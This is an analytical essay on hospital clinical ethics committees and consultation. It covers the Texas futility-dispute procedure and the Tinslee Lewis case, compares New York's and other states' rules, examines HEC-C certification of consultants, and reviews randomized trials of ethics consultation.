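Norway requires its hospital trusts to have a clinical ethics committee, and the Centre for Medical Ethics at the University of Oslo supports and trains the members. The committees discuss individual cases and give advice, but clinicians remain responsible for treatment. In the United Kingdom, no law requires a hospital to have an ethics committee, and most committee members are volunteers with other jobs. Research on the British committees is scarce. None of the 48 evaluations of ethics consultation that Bell and colleagues found came from the United Kingdom,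 while four came from Norway and five from the Netherlands.

### Patients and families who are not in the room

Critics of moral case deliberation object that staff often discuss a patient's care without the patient or family present. The problem also arises outside the Netherlands. Masel and colleagues say that Austrian consultations only rarely serve patients and relatives themselves, and an English judge has criticized discussing a patient without the family. But their absence is especially serious for a method that relies on exchanging perspectives, because a perspective that nobody brings to the meeting can't become part of the group's shared understanding.

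Harry's case shows what can go wrong. He had repeatedly said that he wanted to go home. Stolper and colleagues explain that his disability prevented him from attending, and a group that mostly preferred that he stay decided that his wish was really about promises. They may have understood him correctly, but nobody could ask him during the session. The group also didn't ask whether he had the capacity to choose where to live, which an American consultant would have wanted to know first. His relatives did attend, but they wanted above all to protect him, so they couldn't speak for him where his wish conflicted with that protection.

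As a partial safeguard when someone is absent, the facilitator should ask whether the group has represented that person well enough, and the group can plan to check its conclusions with the person afterward. Stolper and colleagues say this check matters most when the answer depends heavily on the absent person's view, as it did with Harry. The former caregiver's conversation with him could have been such a check if the caregiver had asked what he wanted as well as explaining why he couldn't have it.

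Supporters can also reply that the sessions exist to help staff, and that patients keep all their rights outside them. Staff may need a place to admit that they are unsure, or that they find a family exhausting. Brännström and colleagues mention interviews in which staff called such meetings an "ethical free zone". This reply is good when the group discusses its own conduct, such as how to speak to an angry relative, but poor when the group decides where a person will live or which treatment will stop.

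Some sessions do include relatives or patients, as *Addressing harm in moral case deliberation* notes, and interest in involving them is growing. Staff also want better interaction with patients and families, which they raised in their written answers to the 2019 survey even though it wasn't on the list of outcomes. The revised questionnaire has one item on whether staff respond to the values and needs of patients and families, and another on whether staff can explain the care they give to them, but staff answer both. De Snoo-Trimp, de Vet and colleagues recommend studies that ask patients what the sessions should achieve.

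Including the family would not always settle the case. Mrs. Hale's nurse could present the argument at the bedside as her moment of heat, to a group that included both children. The daughter might explain what she fears, and the son might listen. But the facilitator would not give a verdict and the group would not have to agree, so the session could end with Mrs. Hale still on the ventilator and neither child able to overrule the other.

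## The case for committees that decide

Under Maryland law, when relatives with equal standing disagree about a patient's care, as Mrs. Hale's children do, the physician or one of the relatives must refer the case to the hospital's ethics committee. A physician who then follows the committee's recommendation is not liable for acting without valid consent. *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns* (Pope, 2014) describes this rule and a similar one in Delaware. Such a committee could end the dispute over the ventilator even if neither of Mrs. Hale's children changed their mind.

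Few committees have this much power. Pope sorts them by whether anyone has to consult them and whether anyone has to follow their advice, a classification that another law professor, John Robertson, proposed in 1984. Consulting most American committees is optional, and so is following their advice.

### When ASBH accepts a ruling

ASBH opposes using the full committee for ordinary consultations, but it accepts the committee's rulings on patients who have neither capacity nor a surrogate, and on demands for treatment that the care team considers inappropriate. It does not include disagreements between surrogates among these exceptions.

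Facilitation requires a decision-maker for the consultant to help. If Mrs. Hale had no children or friends, the consultant would have nobody to explain the acceptable options to. According to Pope, some hospitals let the attending physician decide for such patients, and others ask a court to appoint a guardian. Texas requires the agreement of a second physician who either is not involved in the patient's treatment or represents the ethics committee. As of 2014, Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia and Tennessee listed the ethics committee as a possible surrogate, after relatives and close friends. Florida gave committees a veto over withdrawing life support from patients in a persistent vegetative state who had no surrogate.

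Mrs. Hale's physician already thinks that life with severe disability is a poor outcome. With sole authority, the physician could act on that opinion without convincing anyone. A committee would at least make the physician defend it. But a committee can't supply what a relative knows, such as the remark about the nursing home, and nobody would complain if the committee decided carelessly.

Under ASBH's rules, clinicians decide which treatments are medically appropriate. But when they call a treatment that a family demands "inappropriate," they often mean that it works but isn't worth giving, which is partly a moral judgment. Lawyers and physicians call conflicts over such demands futility disputes. Sending them to a committee keeps one physician's values from deciding the case.

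### Why supporters prefer a committee to a court

Supporters start from the fact that a futility dispute affects the patient even if no one rules on it. While the parties argue, the ventilator stays on, and any pain the patient is in continues.

Courts can rule on these disputes, but Pope writes that lawyers and judges usually consider them poorly suited to the task because they are slow, expensive, adversarial and open to the public. In futility cases, judges typically order treatment to continue until a full hearing, and the patient often dies before then.

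Judges can also be wrong. In 2005 a Massachusetts girl, Haleigh Poutre, suffered severe brain injuries after a beating, and her doctors declared that she was in a persistent vegetative state. The state's highest court approved the removal of life support. She then began to breathe on her own and follow simple commands. In response, Massachusetts passed a law requiring a written recommendation from the hospital's ethics committee in such cases.

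The argument from fairness is that a known procedure is better than a struggle at the bedside. Pope says clinicians outside Texas usually give in to demands for treatment they consider inappropriate, because the law requires it or because they aren't sure what it requires. A family that threatens to sue may therefore get months of treatment, while a more deferential family agrees to stop. A written procedure gives both families the same notice, the same meeting and an explanation of the result.

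Giving a committee formal authority can also make explicit the power it already has in practice. In a Montreal case that Pope recounts, Phebe Mantha's parents wanted to end life support for their daughter, who had severe disabilities, and her doctors agreed. The ethics committee disagreed, and the parents gave in because they believed they needed its permission. They later sued the hospital for failing to tell them that the committee could only advise. If families treat a committee's opinion as a ruling, there is a good case for giving them the protections that come with a ruling.

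### The Texas procedure

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 was the first state law to offer a way of resolving futility disputes outside court, according to *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003). Its drafters wanted to encourage dialogue and keep families and hospitals away from judges where possible, as *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* (2006) reports. Before the legislature amended it in 2023, the procedure had six main steps:

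1. A physician refuses to carry out a treatment decision made by or for a patient. The hospital's ethics or medical committee must review the refusal. The physician can't sit on the committee, and the patient stays on life support during the review.
2. The hospital gives the patient or surrogate at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, along with a statement of their rights and a list of providers who might accept the patient or help find someone who will.
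3. The patient or surrogate may attend the meeting, and later receives a written explanation of the decision.
4. If the committee agrees that the treatment is inappropriate, the physician must make a reasonable effort to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide it.
5. Life support continues for ten days after the family receives the decision. A judge may extend this period only if the evidence shows a reasonable expectation of finding a willing provider.
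6. If nobody has accepted the patient by then, the doctors may stop life support, but they must go on treating pain.

A neighboring section of the Texas Health and Safety Code, *Liability for Failure to Effectuate Directive*, protects doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. *Medical futility in Texas* calls the combination of a deadline, a mandatory committee review and probable immunity unique in the United States.

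Kapottos and Youngner explain in *The Texas Advanced Directive Law* that the Act deliberately left futility undefined and left the question to each hospital's process. They think the process works constructively in the cases that reach it, although they criticize the law's incomplete application. People who can't agree on what counts as futile may still agree on a procedure. But without a definition, two committees could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same patient, and a judge couldn't determine which was right.

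### Tinslee Lewis

Tinslee Lewis was born two months early in February 2019, with a severely malformed heart. Surgeons at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth operated on her several times. After a crisis that July, she needed a ventilator constantly, and the staff kept her deeply sedated. Her doctors concluded that she was suffering and that more surgery wouldn't help. Her mother, Trinity Lewis, didn't believe Tinslee was suffering as they described or was beyond hope. Children's hospitals in Boston and Houston also saw no surgical options and declined to take her.

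Her physician started the Texas procedure in September. On Friday, October 25, the committee's chair wrote to Lewis that the committee would meet the following Wednesday. Twenty-two members came, 19 of them hospital employees. They listened to the physician, Lewis and Lewis's father during a two-hour meeting. They then deliberated in private for 30 to 45 minutes and voted unanimously to end life support. The hospital promised to continue it until November 10, and on that day Lewis sued.

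A trial judge declined to order the hospital to keep treating Tinslee while the case went on. In July 2020 an appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, with Justice Wade Birdwell writing the majority opinion.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process applies to government, so the majority first had to explain why a private hospital owed it to Lewis. Birdwell reasoned that only the state may override a parent's medical decision for a child or define the lawful ways of dying. Texas had given both powers to the hospital, so the hospital had to provide due process as a government would.

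In Birdwell's view it probably hadn't. Lewis had two full business days and part of a third to prepare. Until the formal notice arrived, nobody had told her that the committee would make the final decision. The parents in Montreal, by contrast, thought that advice was binding. Lewis had no guaranteed right to present a medical expert, and the committee had no written standard of proof. Its chair testified that the members considered the burdens and benefits to the patient.

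Under the Texas Act, the mother of a dying child had little more than the right to attend the committee's meeting. Birdwell compared this with the rules that apply when a hospital takes action against a doctor over the quality of their work. The doctor gets at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, and may have a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses.

Dissenting in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, Judge Gabriel (2020) argued that the hospital's decision was not state action. On that view, families in private hospitals can't rely on the Constitution for a fair hearing, and the legislature would have to provide one.

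The majority held only that Lewis had shown she would probably win on her claim about procedure, which was enough to keep Tinslee on life support until a trial. It didn't decide whether the Act was unconstitutional as a whole, although Cook Children's Medical Center told the Texas Supreme Court in its *Emergency Motion to Expedite* (2020) that the ruling had struck down the law.

The case also supported the complaint that courts are slow. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the two sides were still arguing about a trial date well over a year after Lewis sued. The hospital wanted July, and the family wanted the following January.

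Tinslee went home on April 7, 2022, at age three. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that had supported the family, said her health had steadily improved (AP, *Texas girl at center of life support battle leaves hospital*, 2022). Her physician had testified at the original hearing that she would probably not live another six months, even on life support.

If the hospital had acted on the committee's decision in November 2019, she would almost certainly have died then. Physicians in Boston and Houston had also seen no surgical way forward, so loyalty to the hospital can't fully explain the mistake. Her survival doesn't settle how much she suffered in the meantime. The hospital said that she could feel nothing except pain, and her mother said that the hospital had grossly mischaracterized her condition. The clearest lesson is that Lewis needed more than a few days to look for a doctor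 who saw the case differently.

### The due-process critique

Lawyers had raised this problem long before the Lewis case. The law professor Susan Wolf argued in 1991 that ethics committees were affecting patients' rights without giving patients due process, such as notice and a chance to be heard. She believed a committee could respect those rights and still be caring.

Pope argues that committees began as advisers and never adapted to their new power. He finds that they often lack independence, a diverse enough membership, training, money and sound procedures, and he worries that their decisions may be biased, careless or arbitrary as a result. He still considers the Texas Act worth repairing. The full title of his *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2016) calls it "nearly a model", and his *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* describes it as a commendable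 attempt to balance efficiency and fairness. But he thinks it gives efficiency too much weight.

Defenders can reply that each new safeguard makes the committee more like the courts it was meant to replace. Hearings with lawyers and expert witnesses could take weeks, and a mother who has watched her lawyer cross-examine her child's doctor may find it harder to work with that doctor afterward. Birdwell answers that these drawbacks are small compared with a life. If a committee wrongly continues treatment, it can reconsider later, but nobody can undo a mistaken withdrawal. This is a strong reason for more safeguards when a patient wants to live or a surrogate says so. It is weaker if the treatment is causing severe pain, because nobody can undo those weeks of pain either.

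### The 2023 amendments

Texas's revised procedure took effect on September 1, 2023. The table compares the older rules with the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023).

| | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | Patients with or without capacity | Only patients who lack capacity or can't communicate |
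| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | 7 calendar days |
| Life support after the decision | 10 days | 25 days |
| The family's part in the meeting | The surrogate may attend | The surrogate may present a case, and may bring close relatives and up to four other people, such as a lawyer or physician |
| Basis for the decision | "Medically inappropriate", with no definition | Five factors to consider, and no judgments about quality of life |

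Some hospitals are more willing to accept a patient who has already had the windpipe operation that Mrs. Hale would need to stay on a ventilator. Under another change, if a hospital says so, the patient's current doctors must perform the operation, as long as it is medically reasonable and the surrogate consents. The 25 days don't begin until after the operation.

The longer periods address much of Lewis's complaint about time. The limit on quality-of-life judgments is harder to apply. The committee must consider whether the treatment would prolong dying or hasten death, cause substantial and measurable pain that its benefit doesn't outweigh, seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, fit the prevailing standard of care, or contradict the patient's clearly documented wishes. Under the statute, a decision based on these factors is not a judgment about quality of life.

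That declaration is doubtful in the case of pain, because a committee can't decide whether another month of life outweighs a month of pain without some idea of what the month is worth to the patient. Still, the rule excludes the cruder argument that a severely disabled life isn't worth sustaining. If both of Mrs. Hale's children wanted the ventilator, a Texas committee couldn't overrule them just because her physician considers permanent nursing care a poor outcome. Her remark about the nursing home wouldn't count as a documented wish.

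The amendments don't require any outsiders on the committee. Judges still can't review whether its decision was right, and can only allow more time to look for a transfer.

Hospitals must also report on their reviews to the state, and these reports may eventually show how often committees side with doctors. The first annual report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), covers September to December 2023 and records no submissions. Some hospitals may still have used the procedure, because they have 180 days after notifying the surrogate to report. The chair of the committee at Cook Children's testified that doctors there used the procedure "maybe once a year", and denied that the committee was a rubber stamp.

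### Committees from several hospitals

Longer notice does not remove the conflict of interest of members who work for the hospital whose decision they are reviewing. *Multi-Institutional Healthcare Ethics Committees* (Pope, 2009) proposes moving the power to decide to committees drawn from several institutions, so that no hospital controls the result of its own dispute. A shared committee could also afford better training and recruit members with more varied backgrounds than a small hospital can.

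Pope describes four models, including a joint committee and a "quasi-appellate" committee. New Jersey has had shared committees since the 1990s, when it set up a regional network to serve its nearly 400 long-term care facilities. When an approved committee has reviewed a decision to withdraw life support from an elderly resident who lacks capacity, the facility no longer has to report the decision to the state's ombudsman.

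Pope expects objections about cost, distance, legal liability and confidentiality, but sees hospitals' lack of motivation as the biggest obstacle. The existing arrangement serves their interests and satisfies the few rules that apply to them.

The Lewis case suggests another limit, which is that a committee of physicians from Boston and Houston might have voted the same way as the one in Fort Worth, since specialists tend to learn from the same studies and share a sense of when to stop treatment. Physicians at hospitals that take turns judging one another's cases might also hesitate to rule against colleagues who will soon be judging theirs. Even so, a mother who loses before people with no stake in the hospital has more reason to believe they listened to her. To get a different medical opinion, she would need the right to bring her own expert, which the Texas amendments now give her.

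### New York's narrower grant of power

New York gives its ethics review committees less to decide, since their advice is nonbinding except in a few listed situations. Each hospital must have a committee or join one that serves several hospitals, according to *Ethics review committees*, a copy of the statute. The text published by the New York State Senate requires at least five members from different disciplines.

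Pope describes three situations in which a decision needs the committee's approval:

- A surrogate for a nursing home resident wants to refuse life-sustaining treatment other than cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A court can approve this instead.
- An emancipated minor with capacity makes a decision about life-sustaining treatment.
- A surrogate for a hospital patient wants to stop or withhold tube feeding or fluids, and the attending physician objects.

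In the cases involving surrogates, a New York committee reviews a decision to forgo treatment that the surrogate has already made. Unlike a Texas committee, it can't authorize doctors to stop life support against the surrogate's wishes. If it wrongly rejects the surrogate's decision, the patient's treatment will usually continue, which can be cruel but leaves time to correct the error.

The states also protect doctors on different terms. Texas grants immunity to doctors who follow the procedure. New York State Senate's *Immunity* protects committee members and clinicians who act "reasonably and in good faith", so a New York doctor can't rely on following the procedure alone for protection.

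The narrower power leaves many disputes unresolved. A New York hospital that believes it is hurting a child by keeping her alive can ask its committee to advise the family, but the committee can't end the treatment. Mrs. Hale's son and daughter could ask the same committee for help with their disagreement, but either could ignore its advice.

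## Whether competence can be defined, tested and certified

Mrs. Hale's children can ignore an ethics consultant's advice, but they can't easily tell whether the consultant is competent. About four in ten American consultants learned the work without formal supervision, and most do it alongside another job. ASBH has tried to give hospitals and families some assurance, first by describing what a competent consultant knows and does, and since 2018 by supporting an exam for individual consultants.

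### Three editions of a standard

The first edition of the Core Competencies appeared in 1998, the year three older associations merged to form ASBH. The task force that wrote it offered the competencies as voluntary guidance and thought it was too early to certify anyone. The second edition, in 2011, asked everyone who does consultations to meet its standards. A code of ethics for consultants followed in 2014, and ASBH had a certification program by 2018.

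ASBH's *Use Case*, an account of an ethics program at the Californian hospital system Sutter Health, describes the main change in the third edition as a shift in focus from the consultation to the consultant. Sutter assesses its trainees against the book from the start, partly because fellowship programs for clinical ethicists have no common standards of their own.

The review draft of the third edition also widened the job by requiring consultants to have at least basic skill in writing hospital policy, answering general questions about ethics, teaching, and serving on other hospital committees. ASBH reasons that a good policy helps patients who never have a consultation, and that people can write one without the time pressure of a live case. The draft no longer uses the full committee in ordinary consultations, because some hospitals had been relying on the number of people in the room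 to make up for skills that none of them had.

ASBH kept its rule for teams. Every member needs basic knowledge and skill in all areas, and each area needs at least one member whose knowledge and skill are advanced. A consultant who works alone needs advanced knowledge and skill in every area.

| | What it covers | Basic level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nine areas, including moral theory, health law, clinical care, hospital policy and the beliefs of local patients | Understands in general what informed consent and capacity require | Also understands the limits of consent, and how coercion, persuasion and nudging differ |
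| Skills | Analyzing a case, managing the process and dealing with people | Can list the ethically acceptable options | Can weigh the options and give an ethical justification for them |
| Attributes | Integrity, compassion, courage, honesty, humility, prudence, curiosity, tolerance and trustworthiness | Every consultant needs all of them | No separate level |

Mrs. Hale's consultant needed all three. She knew that the children had equal standing, got the physician to explain what "meaningful recovery" meant, and had the patience to let the daughter talk about her grief before asking what her mother would want.

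Knowledge is easier to acquire than skills or attributes. Consultants can get the basics from reading, conferences or a one-week course, while skills take practice, which is scarce in a hospital with three cases a year. ASBH has had trouble even naming the attributes. The first edition called them "character", and some scholars prefer "virtue", but the drafters of the third edition settled on "attributes" because it "seemed value neutral". Neutrality is an odd aim for a list that includes honesty and courage. The choice probably reflects a reluctance to suggest that consultants are better people than the families they advise.

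### The HEC-C exam

The main test of individuals is the exam for the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified credential, or HEC-C. According to ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020), candidates need a bachelor's degree in any subject and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years. The certifying commission checks a random sample of applications by asking for a transcript and contacting a supervisor or colleague.

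The hours requirement for certification excludes many people who do consultations now. If a case takes ten hours, a consultant who works on three cases a year will have 120 hours after four years. People at busy hospitals can qualify much more easily.

The exam lasts three hours and has 110 multiple-choice questions, ten of which are unscored trial questions. Some stand alone and others refer to a short scenario. Assessing a case accounts for 32% of the exam and analyzing it for 28%, and the rest covers the consultation process and quality improvement. Candidates can take the exam at a test center or at home while a proctor watches by webcam. They can retake it as often as they like if they fail. Those who pass must renew the credential after five years.

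The commission sets the pass mark using the modified Angoff technique. A group of experts reads each question and estimates the probability that a minimally competent candidate would answer it correctly. The commission multiplies the average estimate by the number of questions. If the average were 0.7, for example, a candidate would need to answer about 70 of the 100 scored questions correctly, before an adjustment for measurement error. The commission then converts the scores to a common scale, so that nobody gains from taking an easier version of the exam.

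This is a respectable way to set a pass mark, and licensing exams in other fields use it too, but the experts have to agree on what minimal competence is. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* reported in 2023 that the field had no clear consensus on what experience and education make a consultant competent, or on how to assess competence.

*Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination* (Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues, 2019) reports that 138 candidates took the first exam in November 2018. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* gives an early count of 225 applications and 209 people certified. The pass rate can't be calculated from these numbers, since some applicants may not have taken the exam yet. By June 2023, 779 people had earned the credential, or about 3% of the estimated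 27,000 people who do ethics consultations in American hospitals.

Uptake has been slow, perhaps partly because consultants gain little from certification. In 2021 the exam cost $450 for ASBH members and $650 for others. The task force working to expand the program surveyed 134 certified consultants in late 2022. Only about half said their employer had paid any of the fees, and one in ten had received a raise, a promotion or both. Relias Media reports that some hospitals now list the HEC-C as "preferred" in job advertisements, so the incentive may grow.

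### Judgment at the bedside

ASBH has described the credential in different ways. The 2020 handbook told candidates that it validates their knowledge and skills. *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, an ASBH web page for prospective applicants, states that the credential endorses "your knowledge of key concepts in healthcare ethics, affirming basic competence". In a footnote to the draft standards, however, ASBH concedes that the exam "does not directly assess the candidate's skills", although it does test the knowledge on which those skills depend.

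That knowledge is worth testing. A multiple-choice question could catch a mistake like that of Mrs. Hale's nurse, who assumed that the daughter was the surrogate. A scenario can also test some judgment, such as what a consultant should do first when two siblings disagree.

But a candidate who correctly picks "interview each sibling separately" may still interview them badly. He might ask the son leading questions or talk over the daughter when she starts to cry. The exam also always lists the possible answers, while Mrs. Hale's consultant had to find an option that neither side had proposed.

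Multiple-choice questions also need answers that experts accept as correct. Exam writers can ask whether a patient with capacity may refuse dialysis, but they would have trouble scoring a question about whether Mrs. Hale should have the windpipe operation. The exam is probably most informative about competence on questions where consultants already agree, but people often request consultations about questions that consultants dispute.

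The HEC-C certifies only basic competence, which ASBH considers enough for a member of a team. A consultant who handles cases alone should be advanced in every area, and about a fifth of hospitals with an active service use a single consultant for most cases. Even with a good score, the credential doesn't show that someone is qualified to work alone.

To find out whether the exam identifies better consultants, researchers would have to compare consultants' scores with the quality of their consultations. That is difficult because, according to ASBH, the field has no established outcome measures that are both meaningful and measurable.

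### Portfolios and interviews

Before the exam, ASBH tried a method called Quality Attestation, which assessed consultants' past work. Candidates submitted portfolios of their consultations, and trained raters evaluated them, as the bioethicist Claire Horner recalls in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020). Candidates with satisfactory portfolios were then to be interviewed.

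In 2016, Joseph Fins, Eric Kodish and colleagues published the results of a pilot that covered only the portfolios. They evaluated 23 portfolios and concluded that the approach was feasible. The scores were spread fairly widely, so the raters could at least distinguish between candidates.

A portfolio reveals more about a consultant's reasoning than a multiple-choice exam does. A rater can see how the candidate worded the ethics question, which facts the candidate thought were important, and whether the recommendation follows from the analysis. However, candidates choose the cases and write the accounts themselves. A candidate who dominated a meeting may not have noticed, and is unlikely to mention it even if they did. An interviewer could probe further by asking what the candidate would have done if, for example, a patient's daughter had refused to speak to her brother.

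The method also takes a lot of labor. Having two raters spend three hours each on every consultant in the country would take more than 160,000 hours, not counting interviews. A computer can mark an exam for thousands of people with almost no extra work, which probably helps explain why the exam is the method that lasted.

### Reviewing the written record

The Department of Veterans Affairs developed the Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool, which Robert Pearlman and colleagues published in 2016. It assesses the consultation instead of the consultant. Reviewers read the note in the patient's record and consider four elements: the ethics question, the information specific to the case, the ethical analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations. They then judge the consultation as a whole, so an excellent summary of the facts doesn't automatically make up for a poor analysis.

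ASBH suggests the tool for hospitals that have nobody qualified to judge whether a consultant is advanced. Its advantage is that it uses real cases that the consultant didn't select. A reviewer could check whether the note on Mrs. Hale recorded both children's interpretations of her remark about the nursing home and explained why the physician couldn't simply withdraw the ventilator.

But the reviewer would learn little about how the consultant treated people. Notes in the medical record usually leave out who dominated the meeting, and a consultant who writes well can make a bad meeting sound orderly. The reviewer would also have to trust the consultant's version of the facts. If she had misheard the son, the note could contain a careful analysis of something he never said.

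Such a tool is useful only if different reviewers give the same note similar ratings. Pearlman and colleagues called their testing preliminary and recommended more. The draft standards include a less formal alternative, in which the service presents its finished cases to the ethics committee and asks whether the advice was ethically sound. ASBH admits that this is subjective. The committee may also be reviewing its own members' work, since they carry out the consultations in many hospitals.

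Watching consultants at work would test their interpersonal skills more directly. ASBH lists observation by colleagues as one way to monitor quality and points hospitals to a tool from Loyola University Chicago for assessing clinical ethics skills. An observer can see a consultant interrupt a frightened relative, which none of the other methods would reveal. But hospitals with few consultations would have few chances to observe them, and a stranger taking notes could make a family meeting harder.

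### How far hospitals follow the standards

Published standards help families only if the local service follows them. In 2022, Anita Tarzian, Ellen Fox and colleagues reported how closely American general hospitals followed 12 standards from the 2011 edition, based on a sample of 600 hospitals. According to Kusterbeck, adherence was above 75% for only three of the standards.

Their sample left out children's hospitals. Jennifer Walter, a physician who directs the medical ethics department at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and her colleagues later surveyed 104 consultants at children's hospitals in 45 states and found similar overall adherence. The table shows some of the results Kusterbeck reports.

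| Practice | Share of children's hospitals |
|---|---|
| Staff, patients and families may all request a consultation | 100% |
| At least one person with advanced proficiency is available | 77% |
| Consultants always put a brief note in the electronic record | 32% |
| The service formally collects feedback from requesters | 17% |
| The service has a formal plan for responding to egregious ethics violations | 12% |
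| A comprehensive policy covers all aspects of the service | 8% |

The hospitals did best on access and worst on practices that would let others check the work. Walter thinks services with limited resources are putting access ahead of more burdensome tasks. That is a reasonable priority, and it may explain why so few had a comprehensive policy, although 56% of the general hospitals had one. It is a less convincing explanation for missing notes, because ASBH treats a note in the record as part of a competent consultation. The VA tool also requires notes.

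The 32% figure may understate how often consultants document their work, because it excludes those who usually write a note but sometimes don't. The 77% figure may overstate proficiency if respondents were judging themselves or their colleagues.

Low adherence would be more worrying if researchers had shown that the standards improve consultations. Walter told Kusterbeck that most of the standards have no empirical support, though many reflect expert consensus. ASBH also acknowledges that nobody has linked particular consultation steps to better quality. Some standards hardly need a trial, such as letting patients request a consultation, since they can't benefit from a service they aren't allowed to call. It is less obvious that hospitals with a comprehensive policy give better advice.

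### Whether trained consultants agree

If competence included knowing the right answer, competent consultants should mostly agree. But in Fox and Stocking's 1993 survey, consultants' recommendations varied for patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. These patients can't express a wish or take part in a meeting, so consultants who receive the same written description have the same evidence. Differences in their recommendations must come from how they weigh it.

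There is little research on this question. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) followed up the original survey. The disagreement that Nagao and colleagues found involved only four experts.

The 1993 survey predates ASBH. Training and published guidance have improved since then, so consultants may now agree more often. The survey also collected recommendations, whereas Rasmussen would compare the ranges of options that consultants consider acceptable. Researchers could make this comparison by giving many certified consultants the same case.

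### The objection that nobody has the authority to certify

Some critics think better tests would make matters worse. The lawyer Giles Scofield has argued since the early 1990s that a democracy has no place for experts in what other people ought to do. In his view, citizens have equal standing in moral questions, and a credential in ethics would give its holders an authority that nobody has. A patient who disagrees with a certified cardiologist about a drug is probably wrong, but Scofield sees no reason to presume that a certified ethicist knows better than she does whether her life is worth prolonging.

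H. Tristram Engelhardt reached a similar conclusion from his view that secular society has no shared morality. Anyone who writes an ethics exam has to decide which answers are correct, and he thought they could do so only by adopting one moral tradition among many. He also argued, in a 2009 article on credentialing, that consultants actually do a mixture of other jobs, such as explaining the law, managing the hospital's risks and mediating disputes. He thought that calling this mixture "ethics" gives it a moral prestige that its parts wouldn't have separately.

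Together, the two critics present certifiers with a dilemma. If the exam tests moral judgment, the examiners need a moral authority they can't demonstrate, but if it tests law, policy and mediation, the word "ethics" on the certificate is misleading.

The usual reply is that the certificate attests to skill in a process, and most of the tasks in the exam outline support this. Candidates have to know how to gather facts, draw out people's moral views, separate an ethical question from a legal one, and notice how their own values might affect the consultation. Someone can be better than average at all of these without being morally wiser than the other people in the consultation.

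This reply also weakens Engelhardt's complaint about mixed skills. Many occupations combine skills that other people have separately, and a mediator who doesn't know that a patient has the right to refuse treatment could do harm in a hospital. The combination may be worth certifying even if none of its parts is unique.

But the reply doesn't cover everything ASBH asks of consultants, who must also identify which options are ethically acceptable and, at the advanced level, weigh them. ASBH relies on law, policy and professional consensus to keep these judgments from becoming a matter of personal opinion. In its guidance on policy work, it advises that articles contradicting the statements of professional organizations should generally get much less weight. An exam built on such sources mostly tests whether candidates know the consensus. That knowledge is useful to a family, but the consensus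 could be mistaken, and knowing it well doesn't make a consultant more likely to notice the mistake.

ASBH has also claimed more than skill in conducting a consultation. Its draft uses the philosopher David Ozar's account of a profession, in which clients let a professional's judgment settle matters within the professional's expertise, including which action would best meet the client's needs. This is very close to what Scofield fears, and it fits badly with ethics facilitation, in which the patient judges what is best for her. ASBH could answer him more convincingly if it limited its claim to how consultants conduct a consultation.

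Certification also raises a question of self-interest, because ASBH writes the standards, sells the study guides and represents many of the people who gain status from the credential. Bruce and colleagues describe the certifying commission as functionally autonomous, saying that ASBH funds it but doesn't control the essential decisions. One of the commission's seven members represents the public, and an outside body, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, accredited the program in 2022. These arrangements make it harder for ASBH to shape the exam in its own favor. They don't address Scofield's objection, because an accreditor can check that an exam is fair and well constructed without establishing that anyone can be an authority on its subject.

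The reply is strongest for a consultant who keeps to ethics facilitation. Frush and Curlin's adviser needs good judgment about what is best for a patient as well as skill in running a consultation, and the HEC-C exam doesn't test that judgment. If a certified consultant told Mrs. Hale's children that they should let their mother die, her credential would be evidence that she knew the rules about who decides, but they would have to judge her opinion by the reasons she gave.

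## Whether ethics consultation does any good

Even a skilled consultant might make little difference to Mrs. Hale and her children. Researchers have run randomized trials to find out whether patients and families do better with an ethics consultation than without one, but they first have to decide what "better" means. Dr. Brody, an ethics committee member, told American Medical News that testing consultants "assumes you have a yardstick of what counts as a successful resolution", and that the committee didn't claim any certainty about that.

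A consultation could do good in at least four ways. It could satisfy the people involved, resolve their conflict, spare the patient treatment that she doesn't want or can't benefit from, or lead to a better decision than they would have made alone. It can achieve some of these aims without the others, as when a family is grateful for help in agreeing on treatment that the patient would have hated.

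### What the four trials did and found

*Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a 2019 review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, includes four randomized trials of ethics consultation, all in intensive care units. The largest covered 551 adults in seven American hospitals. Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues published it in 2003. Nurses looked for patients whose care already involved a conflict over values or soon would. For example, a family might want every possible treatment while a physician thought further treatment was futile, or relatives might disagree about who should make decisions for the patient.

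A computer then assigned the patients at random. The researchers offered a consultation to the physicians of 278 patients, who could decline it. The other 273 patients received usual care, and their families never learned about the trial. According to AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the trial, the consultants discussed the medical facts, the patient's values, quality of life and the wider context, which are the topics of the four-box method.

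*Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (2003), a summary with comments by the physician Uday Nanavaty, gives the main results. In the consultation group, 173 patients (63%) died in the hospital, compared with 156 (58%) in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the patients who died, those in the consultation group averaged 2.95 fewer days in the hospital (8.66 instead of 11.62), 1.44 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. They also had about one day less of artificial feeding and fluids, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that outcomes for survivors didn't change.

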